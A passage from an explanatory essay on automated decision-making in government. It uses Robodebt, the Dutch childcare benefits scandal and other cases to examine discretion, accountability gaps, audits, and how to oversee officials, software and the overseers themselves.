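The law still allowed officers to demand records from employers, but the way the department arranged the work had taken away their discretion, and the software allowed no exceptions. According to Holmes's report, it had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

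Holmes found that officers had seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and usually with the recipient's agreement. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) instead accepted evidence that officers had long used it as a last resort, when a thorough search had turned up too little information. On both accounts, an officer looked at the particular case first, and averaging was much less dangerous when that officer could see that it didn't fit.

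Bringing people back did not fix the scheme. The website failed so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, and in 2018 it brought in more through labour-hire companies. But they worked under the same rule, which made averaging the default when a recipient did not supply other evidence. The department used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debts in the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20.

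### Robodebt: why nobody stopped it

Holmes found that the scheme was unlawful and that officials had received warnings from the start. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

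The bodies meant to check the department did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, asked about its legal basis. Officials withheld the 2014 advice, then handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers quoted that report for years.

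Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal and went on averaging everyone else's earnings. Since the tribunal did not publish such decisions, few outsiders noticed. A tribunal that corrects one debt at a time can't keep up with a department that sends 20,000 letters a week, unless the department applies each ruling to all debts calculated the same way.

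A law firm advised in 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but officials left its advice in draft. The government stopped the practice only in November 2019, after two recipients went to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General confirmed that averaging alone could not establish a debt. It then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The budget package containing the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Holmes also heard from the mothers of two young men who had become caught up in the scheme and died by suicide.

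### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Officials and judges in the Netherlands produced a disaster similar to Robodebt with a rule they could have applied by hand, which suggests that the danger does not lie in automation alone.

From 2005, the Dutch tax administration paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settled the exact amount later. This payment is separate from the child benefit mentioned earlier. Parents had to pay part of the fees themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the administration treated her as entitled to nothing and reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

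Suppose childcare costs €15,000, the benefit covers €13,000 and the parent can prove only €1,800 of her €2,000 share. She would owe about €170 under a proportionate rule, but the full €13,000 under the all-or-nothing rule that officials applied. Officials also judged that many parents with large debts had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and then refused them an ordinary repayment plan.

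From 2013, the administration used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error. Its inputs included whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials manually checked applications with high scores, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

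But the score only started an inquiry, and many families came under suspicion without it. In 2014, a fraud team stopped the benefits of a couple of hundred families because they all used the same childminding agency. Removing the model would have made the selection fairer, but a parent with a missing receipt would still have lost the entire benefit.

The officials believed the law gave them no choice, and for years the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, agreed. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the same law allowed the administration to reclaim a proportionate amount. The court later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. Tens of thousands of parents suffered because neither officials nor judges thought they could use the discretion that the law had given them all along.

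In 2017 one of the administration's own lawyers advised that it had treated the families at the childminding agency wrongly and should compensate them, but her managers did not follow the advice. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed the government, the civil service, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. This was a limited form of accountability, because an election was already due two months later and the same four parties eventually formed the next government.

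### Nurses in Arkansas and raters in Washington

Officials can also lose their discretion while still meeting the people their decisions affect. In 2016 Arkansas changed how it allotted home care to disabled people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement to recommend hours of care. After the change, they asked a long list of questions, and an algorithm placed each person in a category with a fixed allowance. In *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), the journalist Colin Lecher describes a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. A lawsuit revealed errors in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes. A nurse who visited the woman at home had better evidence of her needs than the algorithm used, but could no longer act on it.

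The US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced software to speed up decisions on disability benefits and let staff override its ratings, but discouraged them from doing so. Bailey (2016), in *Robo-Bureaucrats*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that managers pressed the remaining human raters to accept the software's ratings. The system flagged every override to a supervisor, who then had to deal with any complaint from the veteran. In 2014, raters overrode fewer than 2% of 1.4 million ratings.

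The software consistently awarded more than human raters had, apparently because it could not tell when veterans exaggerated their symptoms. If so, the low override rate was not a sign that the software was good, and raters had reason to step in more often. The direction of the errors helps explain the pressure on them not to. Veterans complain when their ratings go down but not when they get too much, so accepting the software's answer kept everyone in the office out of trouble. This is the defensive failure in the table's top row, and an official who is defensive enough has no discretion in practice.

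### "Must" becomes "may"

Australia has since had a smaller case in which nobody seems to have intended to avoid the law. Australians who claim unemployment benefits have to complete tasks such as attending appointments, and those who repeatedly fail to do so without a reasonable excuse can lose their payments. Until April 2022, the law required that an official *must* reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed *must* to *may*, so an official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to that person's circumstances.

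The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that nobody had changed the software, which still cancelled a payment as soon as an official recorded that the jobseeker had no reasonable excuse. The system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people before the head of the employment department ordered a pause in July 2024, and it automatically cancelled the payments of another 45 people after that.

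An official had looked at each of these cases, so a person was in the loop in the usual sense. The official decided whether the excuse was good enough, but the software then made a second decision, which Parliament had newly given to the official. The officials did not consider that second decision themselves. Adding a button to the screen would not have been enough unless somebody had also told them what it was for.

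The employment department's policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment meant. The department and Services Australia, which paid the benefits, both ran quality checks that missed the problem for two years, perhaps because the checks compared decisions with an outdated procedure.

The Ombudsman published a second report in December 2025, after an investigation that a complaint from ACOSS, the national body for Australian welfare charities, had helped to prompt. According to ACOSS (2025), the report found that the government's attempts to put things right for these people were not fair or reasonable. The employment department, DEWR, accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). The government also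 promised A$44 million, most of it for human decision-makers who will consider individual circumstances, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

More decision-makers could make a difference, and the cost is not prohibitive. ACOSS counts a million temporary payment suspensions in a year, far more than the number of cancellations. If an official spent half an hour on each, including a phone call, and had 30 hours a week for the work, the government would need about 320 officials. That is a lot of people, but private employment services in the same system receive A$1.2 billion a year. The new officials will achieve little, though, if the software still restricts them to answering the same questions as before.

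### Who is left to answer

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson pointed out that so many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The person at the top often knew nothing about the problem, and if everyone is blamed, no individual bears much responsibility. Thompson argued instead that an official is responsible if her own actions or omissions contributed to the harm and neither ignorance nor compulsion excuses her.

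The National Anti-Corruption Commission did much the same with six people Holmes had referred to it over Robodebt. One was Scott Morrison, later prime minister, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as minister. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio that year, and the Cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. The Commission accepted that he had relied on his departments' assurance that no new law was necessary, and that a minister working at that pace could hardly do otherwise. It cleared him and three others of the six.

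It found that two retired senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials in the other department about averaging in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It referred neither for prosecution because the evidence admissible in a criminal court was too weak. Separate disciplinary inquiries had found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. Individuals have therefore been held responsible for some of what happened, but mostly years later, and the corruption findings are about what two officials told colleagues and the Ombudsman, not the false debts themselves.

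These cases show that an accountability gap can open even when a system is predictable. Robodebt and the jobseekers' system followed fixed rules, and anyone who had read the rules could have predicted every result. The Dutch risk model did learn, but the all-or-nothing rule caused most of the harm. Machines that learn may add a different difficulty. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that the makers and users of such a machine cannot predict what it will do once it has learned from experience, and so lack the control that would make it fair to blame them. His argument explains little about these cases but may matter more for AI agents.

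People looking for someone to blame tend to blame whoever was closest. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and a human operator may similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. After the autopilot disconnected, the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, made mistakes and lost control, but others had designed the situation they were in.

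In both benefits scandals, the authorities held claimants responsible before clerks, though claimants had the least control of anyone involved. The Australian department made recipients disprove its calculations, and the Dutch administration treated parents as fraudsters over missing paperwork.

Under what Hood and Lodge call the public service bargain, officials have traditionally accepted narrow limits on what they may decide and in return carried little of the blame for decisions that follow the rules. A clerk in a moral crumple zone stays within those limits but is blamed anyway.

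### Whether the gaps are a design choice

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that automation does not have to produce such gaps. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost because people wrongly treat a machine as an agent that can bear it. They argue that ethics sinks appear only where people have designed the technology or the institution in a way that allows them.

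Their reasoning starts from how a bureaucracy holds its members to account. Officials behave partly because they care about their jobs, their rank and their freedom. A developer can build software that responds to penalties, but can just as easily remove that response, so punishing the software achieves nothing and responsibility has to rest with people. Those people don't need to understand the inside of the system. A manager can't see inside her colleagues' heads either, and judges them by whether their work is right. For Schmitz and Bryson, an AI system is therefore like an agency's forms and procedures, which affect what officials can do but take no responsibility for it. They set three conditions for using one:

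1. The agency maintains clear and just lines of accountability that end with human beings. Those people must have room to decide as well as something to lose.
2. People can verify that the system is working correctly.
3. The system damages neither the agency's legitimacy, meaning that it faithfully carries out the law, nor its stewardship, meaning that it keeps the state stable and capable over the long term.

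Robodebt fails the third condition because averaging contradicted the statute. It also fails the first, since the staff who dealt with recipients had no room to decide. It meets the second, which requires that people can check a system. Officials checked the method in 2014, found that its results nearly always differed from the manual ones, and went ahead. The condition should also require somebody to act on the findings.

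The Dutch risk model fails the second condition because officials could not tell why it had picked out a family. The all-or-nothing rule easily meets that condition, since anyone could check that €200 was missing and that the rule therefore required the parent to repay €13,000. But this check shows only that officials followed the rule, and the rule itself was the problem. Legitimacy would not have been an obvious objection at the time either, because the highest court had approved the rule.

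Stewardship is more relevant to the problem. Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, argue that a civil service stays stable partly because its members have different moral outlooks, so some will question an instruction that others would carry out. A rule without exceptions removes most of the benefit of that variety. But their framework governs when to introduce AI, and administrators could demand €13,000 from a parent without AI. The framework would be more useful as a test for any procedure that removes an administrator's discretion.

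Their optimism about verification also depends on the task. Their example is a system that highlights where two documents disagree, which a person can check by reading both. An official has no similar way to check a prediction that a family will make a false claim, because nothing in the file shows whether the prediction is right.

Still, the central claim that these gaps are design choices is well supported. Australian officials chose to leave out the phone number and the search for evidence, and the Council of State's reversal showed that the Dutch authorities had an alternative. The claim is weakest for the 964 jobseekers, whose payments stopped because two teams each relied on the other. Schmitz and Bryson would call that negligent design, which seems right, but Thompson's problem remains because neither team was responsible for the whole job. An agency can avoid this by naming one person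 who must confirm that the software matches the law whenever either changes.

The benefits office could do the same for its income rule. The clerk who took the call about the £2,400 needs the authority to correct that claim, and someone with the authority to change the software should have to reply when she reports that it counts insurance payments as income. If nobody has that duty, she will be correcting the same mistake in other claims for years. Letting her correct claims also revives the older worry that she will favour claimants she likes.

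## Supervising officials and supervising algorithms

A clerk can misuse her discretion, for example by favouring claimants she likes or by quietly ceasing to apply a rule she thinks is foolish. Economists and political scientists have long studied how to supervise such officials. Much of their advice about inspection works even better on software, but most of their advice about motivation doesn't work at all.

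### The delegation problem

Someone who delegates a task usually knows less about it than the person who does it, and the two may want different things. Economists call the one who delegates the principal and the one who does the task the agent, a usage much older than AI agents. In government these pairs form a chain: parliament delegates to a ministry, the ministry to the head of the benefits office, and the head of the office to the clerks.

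Magazinnik's MIT lecture notes, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, distinguish two ways delegation goes wrong. In moral hazard, a delegate behaves worse once she has the job, for example by slacking when nobody is watching. In adverse selection, the job attracts the wrong people, such as ideologues who want to bend an agency's policy.

The head of the office can't take all discretion back without losing the use of what the clerks know, which is partly why she delegated. Zacka (2017), in *When the State Meets the Street*, describes gaining discretion within hours of starting as a volunteer receptionist at an American antipoverty agency. That morning the agency had stopped seeing people without appointments, so he turned them away and told one angry man that he was just doing his job. In the afternoon a case manager with a free slot told him to send her anyone he thought needed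 to see her. He could then decide who got help, and he found he could hide this by saying he was just doing his job. A manager who looked only at the appointment book would not have known whom he had turned away or why.

Magazinnik also summarises a model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty. In the model, an official has little reason to become an expert unless she can use her expertise. A government that can't match private salaries has to offer her discretion instead, which attracts only people who care a great deal about policy. The agency therefore gets either inexpert clerks who soon leave or experts with strong policy preferences. Real officials are more varied than this, but managers do face the trade-off.

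Software seems to avoid this problem, since an office can buy expertise without offering anyone a career. But software can still reflect other people's interests. Schmitz and Bryson note that an AI system may be biased towards its provider's interests. A model trained on old decisions will also reproduce both the knowledge and the preferences of the officials who made them.

### Inspections and complaints

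*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes a dispute about whether legislators who delegate to experts have given up control. Some scholars assume that the experts will mislead legislators, while others assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. Whether it is enough depends largely on what the oversight consists of.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "police patrol" oversight from "fire alarm" oversight. In police patrol oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing an agency's work and holding hearings. In fire alarm oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights to challenge an agency, and wait for complaints. In the benefits office, a senior officer rechecking files is an example of the first, and the appeals desk is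 an example of the second.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress prefer fire alarms because they want to be re-elected. A patrol spends much of its time on decisions that no voter minds, while a complaint identifies a decision that somebody objects to, and the person complaining has already done the work of investigating it. On this view, Congress had found an efficient way to oversee agencies, although critics thought it had neglected that duty.

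The argument is better at explaining why legislators like complaints than at showing that complaints find errors. To complain, a claimant has to notice that something is wrong, know that she can challenge it and have time to do so, which is easier for a trade association than for a seasonal worker. Magazinnik adds the political scientist Rachel Potter's objection that agencies also choose procedures and can choose ones that protect their own preferences. The Australian officials who left the phone number off the Robodebt letters made it harder for recipients to complain.

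### What gets lost on the way down

Instructions can become distorted as they pass from person to person, even when everyone wants the same thing. The economist Oliver Williamson analysed this problem in a 1967 article on the size of firms, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. Williamson drew on an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

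Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. Call it a. If a is the same at every level, and nobody further down restores what has gone missing, the share that survives k levels is

aᵏ

If each level of an office passes on 90% of what its superior intended, 81% remains after two levels and about 66% after four. Reports lose information in a similar way as they pass up to the head of the office, so she may not find out how much of what she intended was lost.

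Removing a level of management would leave each remaining manager with more people to supervise. Instructions pass down two levels to reach 100 workers if every manager supervises ten people, and three levels if every manager supervises five. If 90% of the original intention survives each level when managers supervise ten people, the taller hierarchy preserves more of it overall only if closer supervision raises that share above 93%.

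Economists have disagreed about how far this limits an organisation's size. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that it sets no limit if employees can't tell when a supervisor is checking them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, citing a later mathematical refutation, and defend the assumption that nobody recovers lost instructions. That assumption seems too pessimistic for a public agency, where a clerk with a garbled memo can still read the statute. The 66% figure illustrates how small losses multiply and is not an estimate for any real office.

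Software removes the levels between the programmer who writes a rule and the individual case. Once the income rule is written, the software applies exactly that rule to every claim. But the levels above the programmer remain, and part of a policy can still be lost between the legislature, the policy staff, the lawyers and the supplier, as happened when Australia's *must* became *may*. If the programmer leaves out a tenth of the policy, it is missing from every decision, whereas if 33 clerks each forget a different tenth, a claimant whom one clerk wrongly refuses might do better with another.

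### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested both inspections and public participation in 608 villages on Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically with a grant of about US$8,800. A local team bought the materials and hired the workers, so its members could bill for rock that never arrived or for work that villagers had done unpaid.

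Before construction began, Olken arranged for randomly chosen villages to be told that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%. After construction, a separate team of engineers dug ten small holes in each road to measure the materials, and surveyed local prices and wages. Olken calculated the missing money as the gap between what the village said it had spent on the road and the engineers' estimate of its cost. Some sand always blows away, so the researchers also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft.

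About 27.7% of spending was missing in villages without a guaranteed audit, compared with 19.2% in villages with one. Olken estimates that guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, though the estimates range from about five to nine depending on the statistical method. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only after engineers had finished measuring. Officials apparently stole less because they expected an audit, not because the auditors corrected anything.

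Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found faults in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and would not convict anyone. Prosecutions were rare anyway. Officials had more reason to fear defeat at the next election and embarrassment at the village meeting where the auditors read their findings aloud. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, the estimates suggest that audits cut the missing share to about 6%. Officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit. The auditors didn't check who got the jobs, so this may have been a substitute for stealing.

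To test public participation, Olken had hundreds of invitations sent out for the meetings where each team accounted for its spending. In some villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the effect on missing money was small and statistically insignificant. The invitations did reduce missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to watch, but not missing materials, which made up most of the cost. The comment forms helped only where schools handed them out, because village leaders could otherwise direct the forms to their own supporters.

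Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in their own *Monitoring Corruption*, build on the same experiment and are more hopeful about participation. They find that participation greatly reduced missing money in villages without a guaranteed audit but had no effect in villages with one. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when a credible auditor is coming. If so, an office that adds inspections should expect fewer useful complaints.

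These audits checked people who might steal. The threat of an audit is probably less effective at preventing honest mistakes, such as a clerk misreading a bank statement, though it may make the clerk read more slowly.

### Inspecting software

A supervisor can inspect software in ways that would be impossible with an official. She can log every input and output, rerun last month's claims, or change one fact in a claim and see whether the answer changes. An official given the same claim twice might remember it, and an official who suspects a test takes more care.

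The benefits office could test the system on 100 invented pairs of claims, with the two claims in each pair identical except that one claimant has received a one-off insurance payment. If the system refuses 90 of the claimants with the payment and none of the others, the office has found the £2,400 mistake before it harms any real claimant. The test takes minutes, and the office can repeat it after every update.

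Colin McCubbins, a Google engineer and the son of the McCubbins who wrote about fire alarms, applies his father's ideas to software in *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*. He counts auditability and repeatability among the theoretical advantages of algorithms, but warns that inspectors may still not understand what they see. Developers can train many versions of a complex model that are about equally accurate overall but treat individual cases differently, so reading the code or the numerical weights reveals little about why one claimant was unlucky. An inspector who can't tell what to repair may have to choose between keeping the whole system and scrapping it.

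His remedy is to standardise the software that supplies the model's data and controls how the office deploys the model, so that inspectors needn't learn a new arrangement for every system. That would make inspection cheaper, though the model would be no easier to understand. Testing the system on invented cases avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't require an explanation of how the model works, but it finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Repeating a test is also less informative if the supplier has since changed the model, or if the system can give different answers to the same claim, as many language models do.

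### Rewards and punishments

The prospect of an audit made the officials on Java behave better, but it doesn't change how software performs. Auditing software helps only if people find the faults and fix them. An office that ignores the findings gains nothing from auditing its software, though auditing its clerks might still make them more careful for a while.

Pay, promotion, shame and dismissal don't influence software either, but they can influence the manager who bought it and the company that sold it. The office could fine the supplier under its contract for every wrongful refusal, which would give the company a reason to run its own tests. But McCubbins doubts that engineers always understand their models well enough to make them comply. The supplier might also do what the village officials did and shift the problem to something nobody measures. If it is fined only for wrongful refusals,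 it can make the system approve more claims, including bad ones.

Unlike officials, software cannot take bribes or hire relatives. In a district where officials take money for approving claims, replacing them with a mediocre program might well be an improvement, provided somebody watches the people who can change the program.

### Colleagues who disagree

Officials also supervise each other informally. Zacka argues that the pressure of dealing with the public pushes staff towards one of three narrow attitudes. The indifferent official processes cases and keeps her distance, the enforcer looks for people breaking the rules, and the caregiver concentrates on the needs of the person in front of her. Each neglects something a good official should consider. An agency with a mixture of attitudes does better, because disagreement acts as an "institutional irritant" that keeps everyone alert to what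 they would otherwise miss. An enforcer may ask whether anyone has checked a claimant's payslips, and a caregiver may ask whether anyone has read the letter from the hospital.

In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that AI systems in government often act as indifferent bureaucrats and can make attitudes within an agency too uniform. Schmitz and Bryson share the concern but object to picturing the software as a group of identical new colleagues, since no particular number of AI systems replaces a particular number of people. They worry more that the remaining staff may be too few, too alike or too restricted to resist an extreme policy. Their description seems better, because an office that goes from 33 clerks to five has lost most of the people who might have objected, no matter what kind of bureaucrat the software resembles.

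The office could imitate disagreement by running models from two suppliers and sending a clerk every claim on which they differ. This would catch some errors, but if both suppliers trained their models on the same past decisions, the models may repeat the same mistakes. A second model also wouldn't replace an official who refuses an instruction or reports it to a journalist. Developers can build refusals into software, but whoever controls the software may be able to remove them from every copy at once, which a manager can't do with 33 clerks.

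This point has limits. Zacka did his fieldwork in a single agency, and a review published by the London School of Economics asks whether he would have reached the same conclusions in prisons or immigration offices. Dissent gives managers a chance to notice a mistake, but they can ignore it. Lawyers inside the Australian and Dutch governments objected to what their agencies were doing, and their superiors carried on.

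### Two hundred wrong decisions

Suppose two benefits offices each decide 10,000 claims a week and get 200 wrong, so both report an error rate of 2%. In one, 33 clerks make about six unrelated mistakes each. In the other, all 200 mistakes come from software that handles irregular income incorrectly, and they affect every claimant who has it.

A reviewer who checks 150 random claims has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error in either office. In the clerks' office, that error is one person's slip, so to find the other 199 someone has to check the remaining files, which takes nearly 1,000 hours at six minutes each. With the software, a single error can lead her to all 200 if she looks into its cause. She can search for irregular income to list the affected claimants, a clerk can redo their claims in 20 hours, and correcting the rule prevents next week's errors. But if the reviewer's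 own manual also defines income incorrectly, she will approve every wrong decision in her sample.

Suppose one wronged claimant in ten complains, so that each office receives 20 complaints a week. The claimants wronged by clerks report 20 different errors, and the office can do little more than correct each decision and retrain any clerk who draws too many complaints. The claimants wronged by the software all report the same error, which helps the office find the fault if one person reads all 20 complaints. If 20 different officers handle them, the office corrects 20 decisions, leaves 180 wrong and does the same again the following week. The Australian tribunal that cancelled Robodebt debts one at a time had much the same problem.

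A fault that affects one kind of person can also produce fewer complaints than errors scattered across all claimants, some of whom will know their rights or know a lawyer. If only one in a hundred people with irregular income complains, the office with the faulty software receives two complaints a week from them and may attribute the errors to chance. If the fault overpays people, the office may receive no complaints.

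The harm is also distributed differently. Suppose the offices reassess the same 10,000 people every month. With scattered errors, about 22% of claimants get at least one wrong decision in a year, but hardly any get more than two. With the faulty software, 2% of claimants get a wrong decision every month. The total number of errors is the same, but a family can cope with one missed payment more easily than with a year of them. Reapplying is also more likely to help when a clerk made the error, because a different clerk may handle the new application, whereas the software will be the same.

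Officials can make systematic errors as well, like the Dutch caseworkers who gave female students smaller grants. Automated offices also have scattered errors, for example when claimants mistype their wages. But software makes systematic errors more likely and can introduce them suddenly. A bad update can affect every claim from the next morning, whereas 33 clerks rarely all start making the same mistake on the same day unless they are instructed to.

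### Where the analogy fails

| | Officials | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Why they depart from instructions | Misunderstanding, self-interest or conviction | Mistakes in the rules, data or training, or the supplier's interests |
| Instructions passed down | Each level may lose something different | Every case gets the same rule, including anything its authors left out |
| Inspection | Slow, and people behave differently when they expect it | Fast and repeatable, though the reasons may stay obscure |
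| Threat of an audit | Can improve behaviour in advance | Affects only the people who build, buy or run the system |
| Pay, promotion, shame and punishment | Effective if the official has something to lose | No effect on the software |
| Internal dissent | Staff can argue, refuse or report wrongdoing | No clear equivalent |
| Typical errors | Scattered, unless staff share a rule or prejudice | Concentrated on cases with a common feature |
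| What a complaint reveals | Usually one mistake | Possibly a fault in every similar case |
| Correction | One person at a time | Everywhere at once, which also spreads a bad correction |

An algorithm is only part of an office, although the table compares it with a group of officials. Raso and Adelmant, in *Bureaucracy*, argue that automation spreads decision-making among people who supply data, people who decide alongside the software and people who design it. In Britain's Universal Credit benefit, for example, software calculates monthly payments from wage data that employers send to the tax office. An employer's mistake can therefore interrupt somebody's benefit even when the software works perfectly, and an inspector who tested only the software would not find the mistake.

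Officials can also stop and think about a case that doesn't fit the rules. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen et al., 2020) points out that rule-based systems and models trained to classify cases can't reconsider their criteria at the moment of decision, although developers can change them afterwards. Newer systems based on language models have narrowed this difference, since they can read a hospital letter that the form has no field for. The office would still have to check whether they give such a letter the right weight, and it can't write tests for circumstances nobody has anticipated.

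Finally, as in the Dutch agencies, taking discretion away from officials tends to move it elsewhere. Pääkkönen and colleagues draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French state monopoly whose rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them a great deal of power over when and how repairs happened. In an automated benefits office, the people who decide which reported faults to fix, and how, have the equivalent power. They know more about the software than the head of the office does, and they may prefer to avoid the work of correcting an income rule. The head then faces the delegation problem again, but with people she can question, reward and dismiss.

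## Overseeing the overseers with a second layer

The head of the benefits office can question or dismiss the people who run its software, but she can't watch them all day. She could appoint others to check their work and the system's. This second layer is the main alternative to continual supervision, and it takes much less time if it checks only part of the work. But its members can also be careless, mistaken or dishonest, so somebody has to check them too.

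### First- and second-degree overseers

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, divides overseers by whether they can shape a decision or only correct it. A first-degree overseer, such as a clerk who reads the system's recommendation and then decides the claim, has "counterfactual influence", meaning that the initial decision could have been different because of her. A second-degree overseer comes in after the decision, like an auditor who reads last month's logs or an appeals officer who reverses a refusal. At Meta, the moderators who decide whether a post stays on Facebook are first-degree overseers, and the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against those decisions, is a second-degree overseer.

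Job titles are a poor guide to which layer of oversight someone belongs to. A programmer who sets how confident the system must be before it refuses a claim influences thousands of decisions, though few people would call her an overseer. Laux would give developers some oversight duties when a system keeps changing in use and the office can't oversee it effectively on its own.

Overseers of either kind may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux therefore proposes designing both roles around distrust. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust because elections, courts and separated powers are all designed on the assumption that officials may misbehave. Laux derives six principles from this idea, and the table applies them to the benefits office.

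| Principle | What the office might do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Show by testing that its overseers catch errors before relying on them |
| Periodical mandates | Change auditors regularly, so that none depends on keeping the office as a client |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide difficult cases |
| Limited competence of institutions | Divide oversight between bodies that can check each other |
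| Justiciability and accountability | Let claimants appeal, and make negligent overseers liable |
| Transparency | Publish how oversight works and how well overseers do in tests |

Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence. New auditors have to learn the system, so changing auditors often may make them worse at finding errors. Groups can amplify their members' mistakes as well as cancel them. European law requires two people for some biometric identification, but two are too few to average out errors. These arguments come from political theory, and Laux doesn't test them on overseers.

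### Who checks the second layer?

A checker needs checking for the same reasons a clerk does, so however many layers the office adds, the last checker will still need checking. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested arranging people in a circle, so that the first person checks the last. But this gives everyone some influence over her own checker, which makes it easier to trade favours.

Strulovici (2021) proves in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that if the monitors in such a chain have no ethical motives, and any two neighbours can privately agree to drop a punishment, then monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited. This is a worst case, since most officials have some ethical motives, but it shows that an office can't make up for corruptible checkers by hiring more of them.

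An office can avoid an endless chain of overseers checking overseers in three ways. It can compare an overseer's verdict with a fact that nobody in the chain controls, such as an employer's payroll record. It can have somebody redo a random sample of her work and make her pay or her job depend on the result. Or it can plant errors in the cases it gives her. Random re-checks still depend on whoever does them, so they work best when the answers can also be checked against an outside source. Planted errors don't have this weakness, because the office already knows the right answers.

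### Ann, Bob and the till

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) works out when an employer can motivate a monitor whose work nobody can see. In the example that opens the 2010 draft, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count.

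In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

The same idea works when the monitor watches a worker. Rahman calls the monitor Robinson and the worker Friday.

1. Friday works only if his pay depends on it, and the owner relies on Robinson to say whether he worked.
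2. Watching takes effort, and only Robinson knows whether he watched.
3. If Friday always worked, Robinson could report this without looking. Friday would then have no reason to work.
4. So the owner occasionally tells Friday, in secret, to do nothing. She pays Robinson only if his report matches the instruction she gave Friday.
5. Robinson can learn the instruction only by watching Friday, so he watches. Friday therefore works whenever the owner asks him to.

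The owner already knows the answer to the question she is asking Robinson, so nobody has to watch him. This ends the regress of overseers, but Friday's work is lost on test days.

Rahman proposes paying more for a correct report when the answer is the rarer one, which lowers the total Ann has to pay. Suppose Bob needs $5 to make counting worth the trouble, and Ann takes money as a test one night in twenty. If she pays a fixed wage for each correct report, Bob can say "no mismatch" every night and be right 95% of the time. Counting earns him only the other 5% of the wage, so the wage has to be at least $100 a night. Under Rahman's proposal, a correct report earns $100 on test nights and about $5.26 on other nights. Either guess then earns Bob $5 a night on average. Counting earns him $10, or $5 after subtracting $5 for his trouble, so slightly higher payments are enough to make him count.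 Ann pays about $10 a night on average instead of $100.

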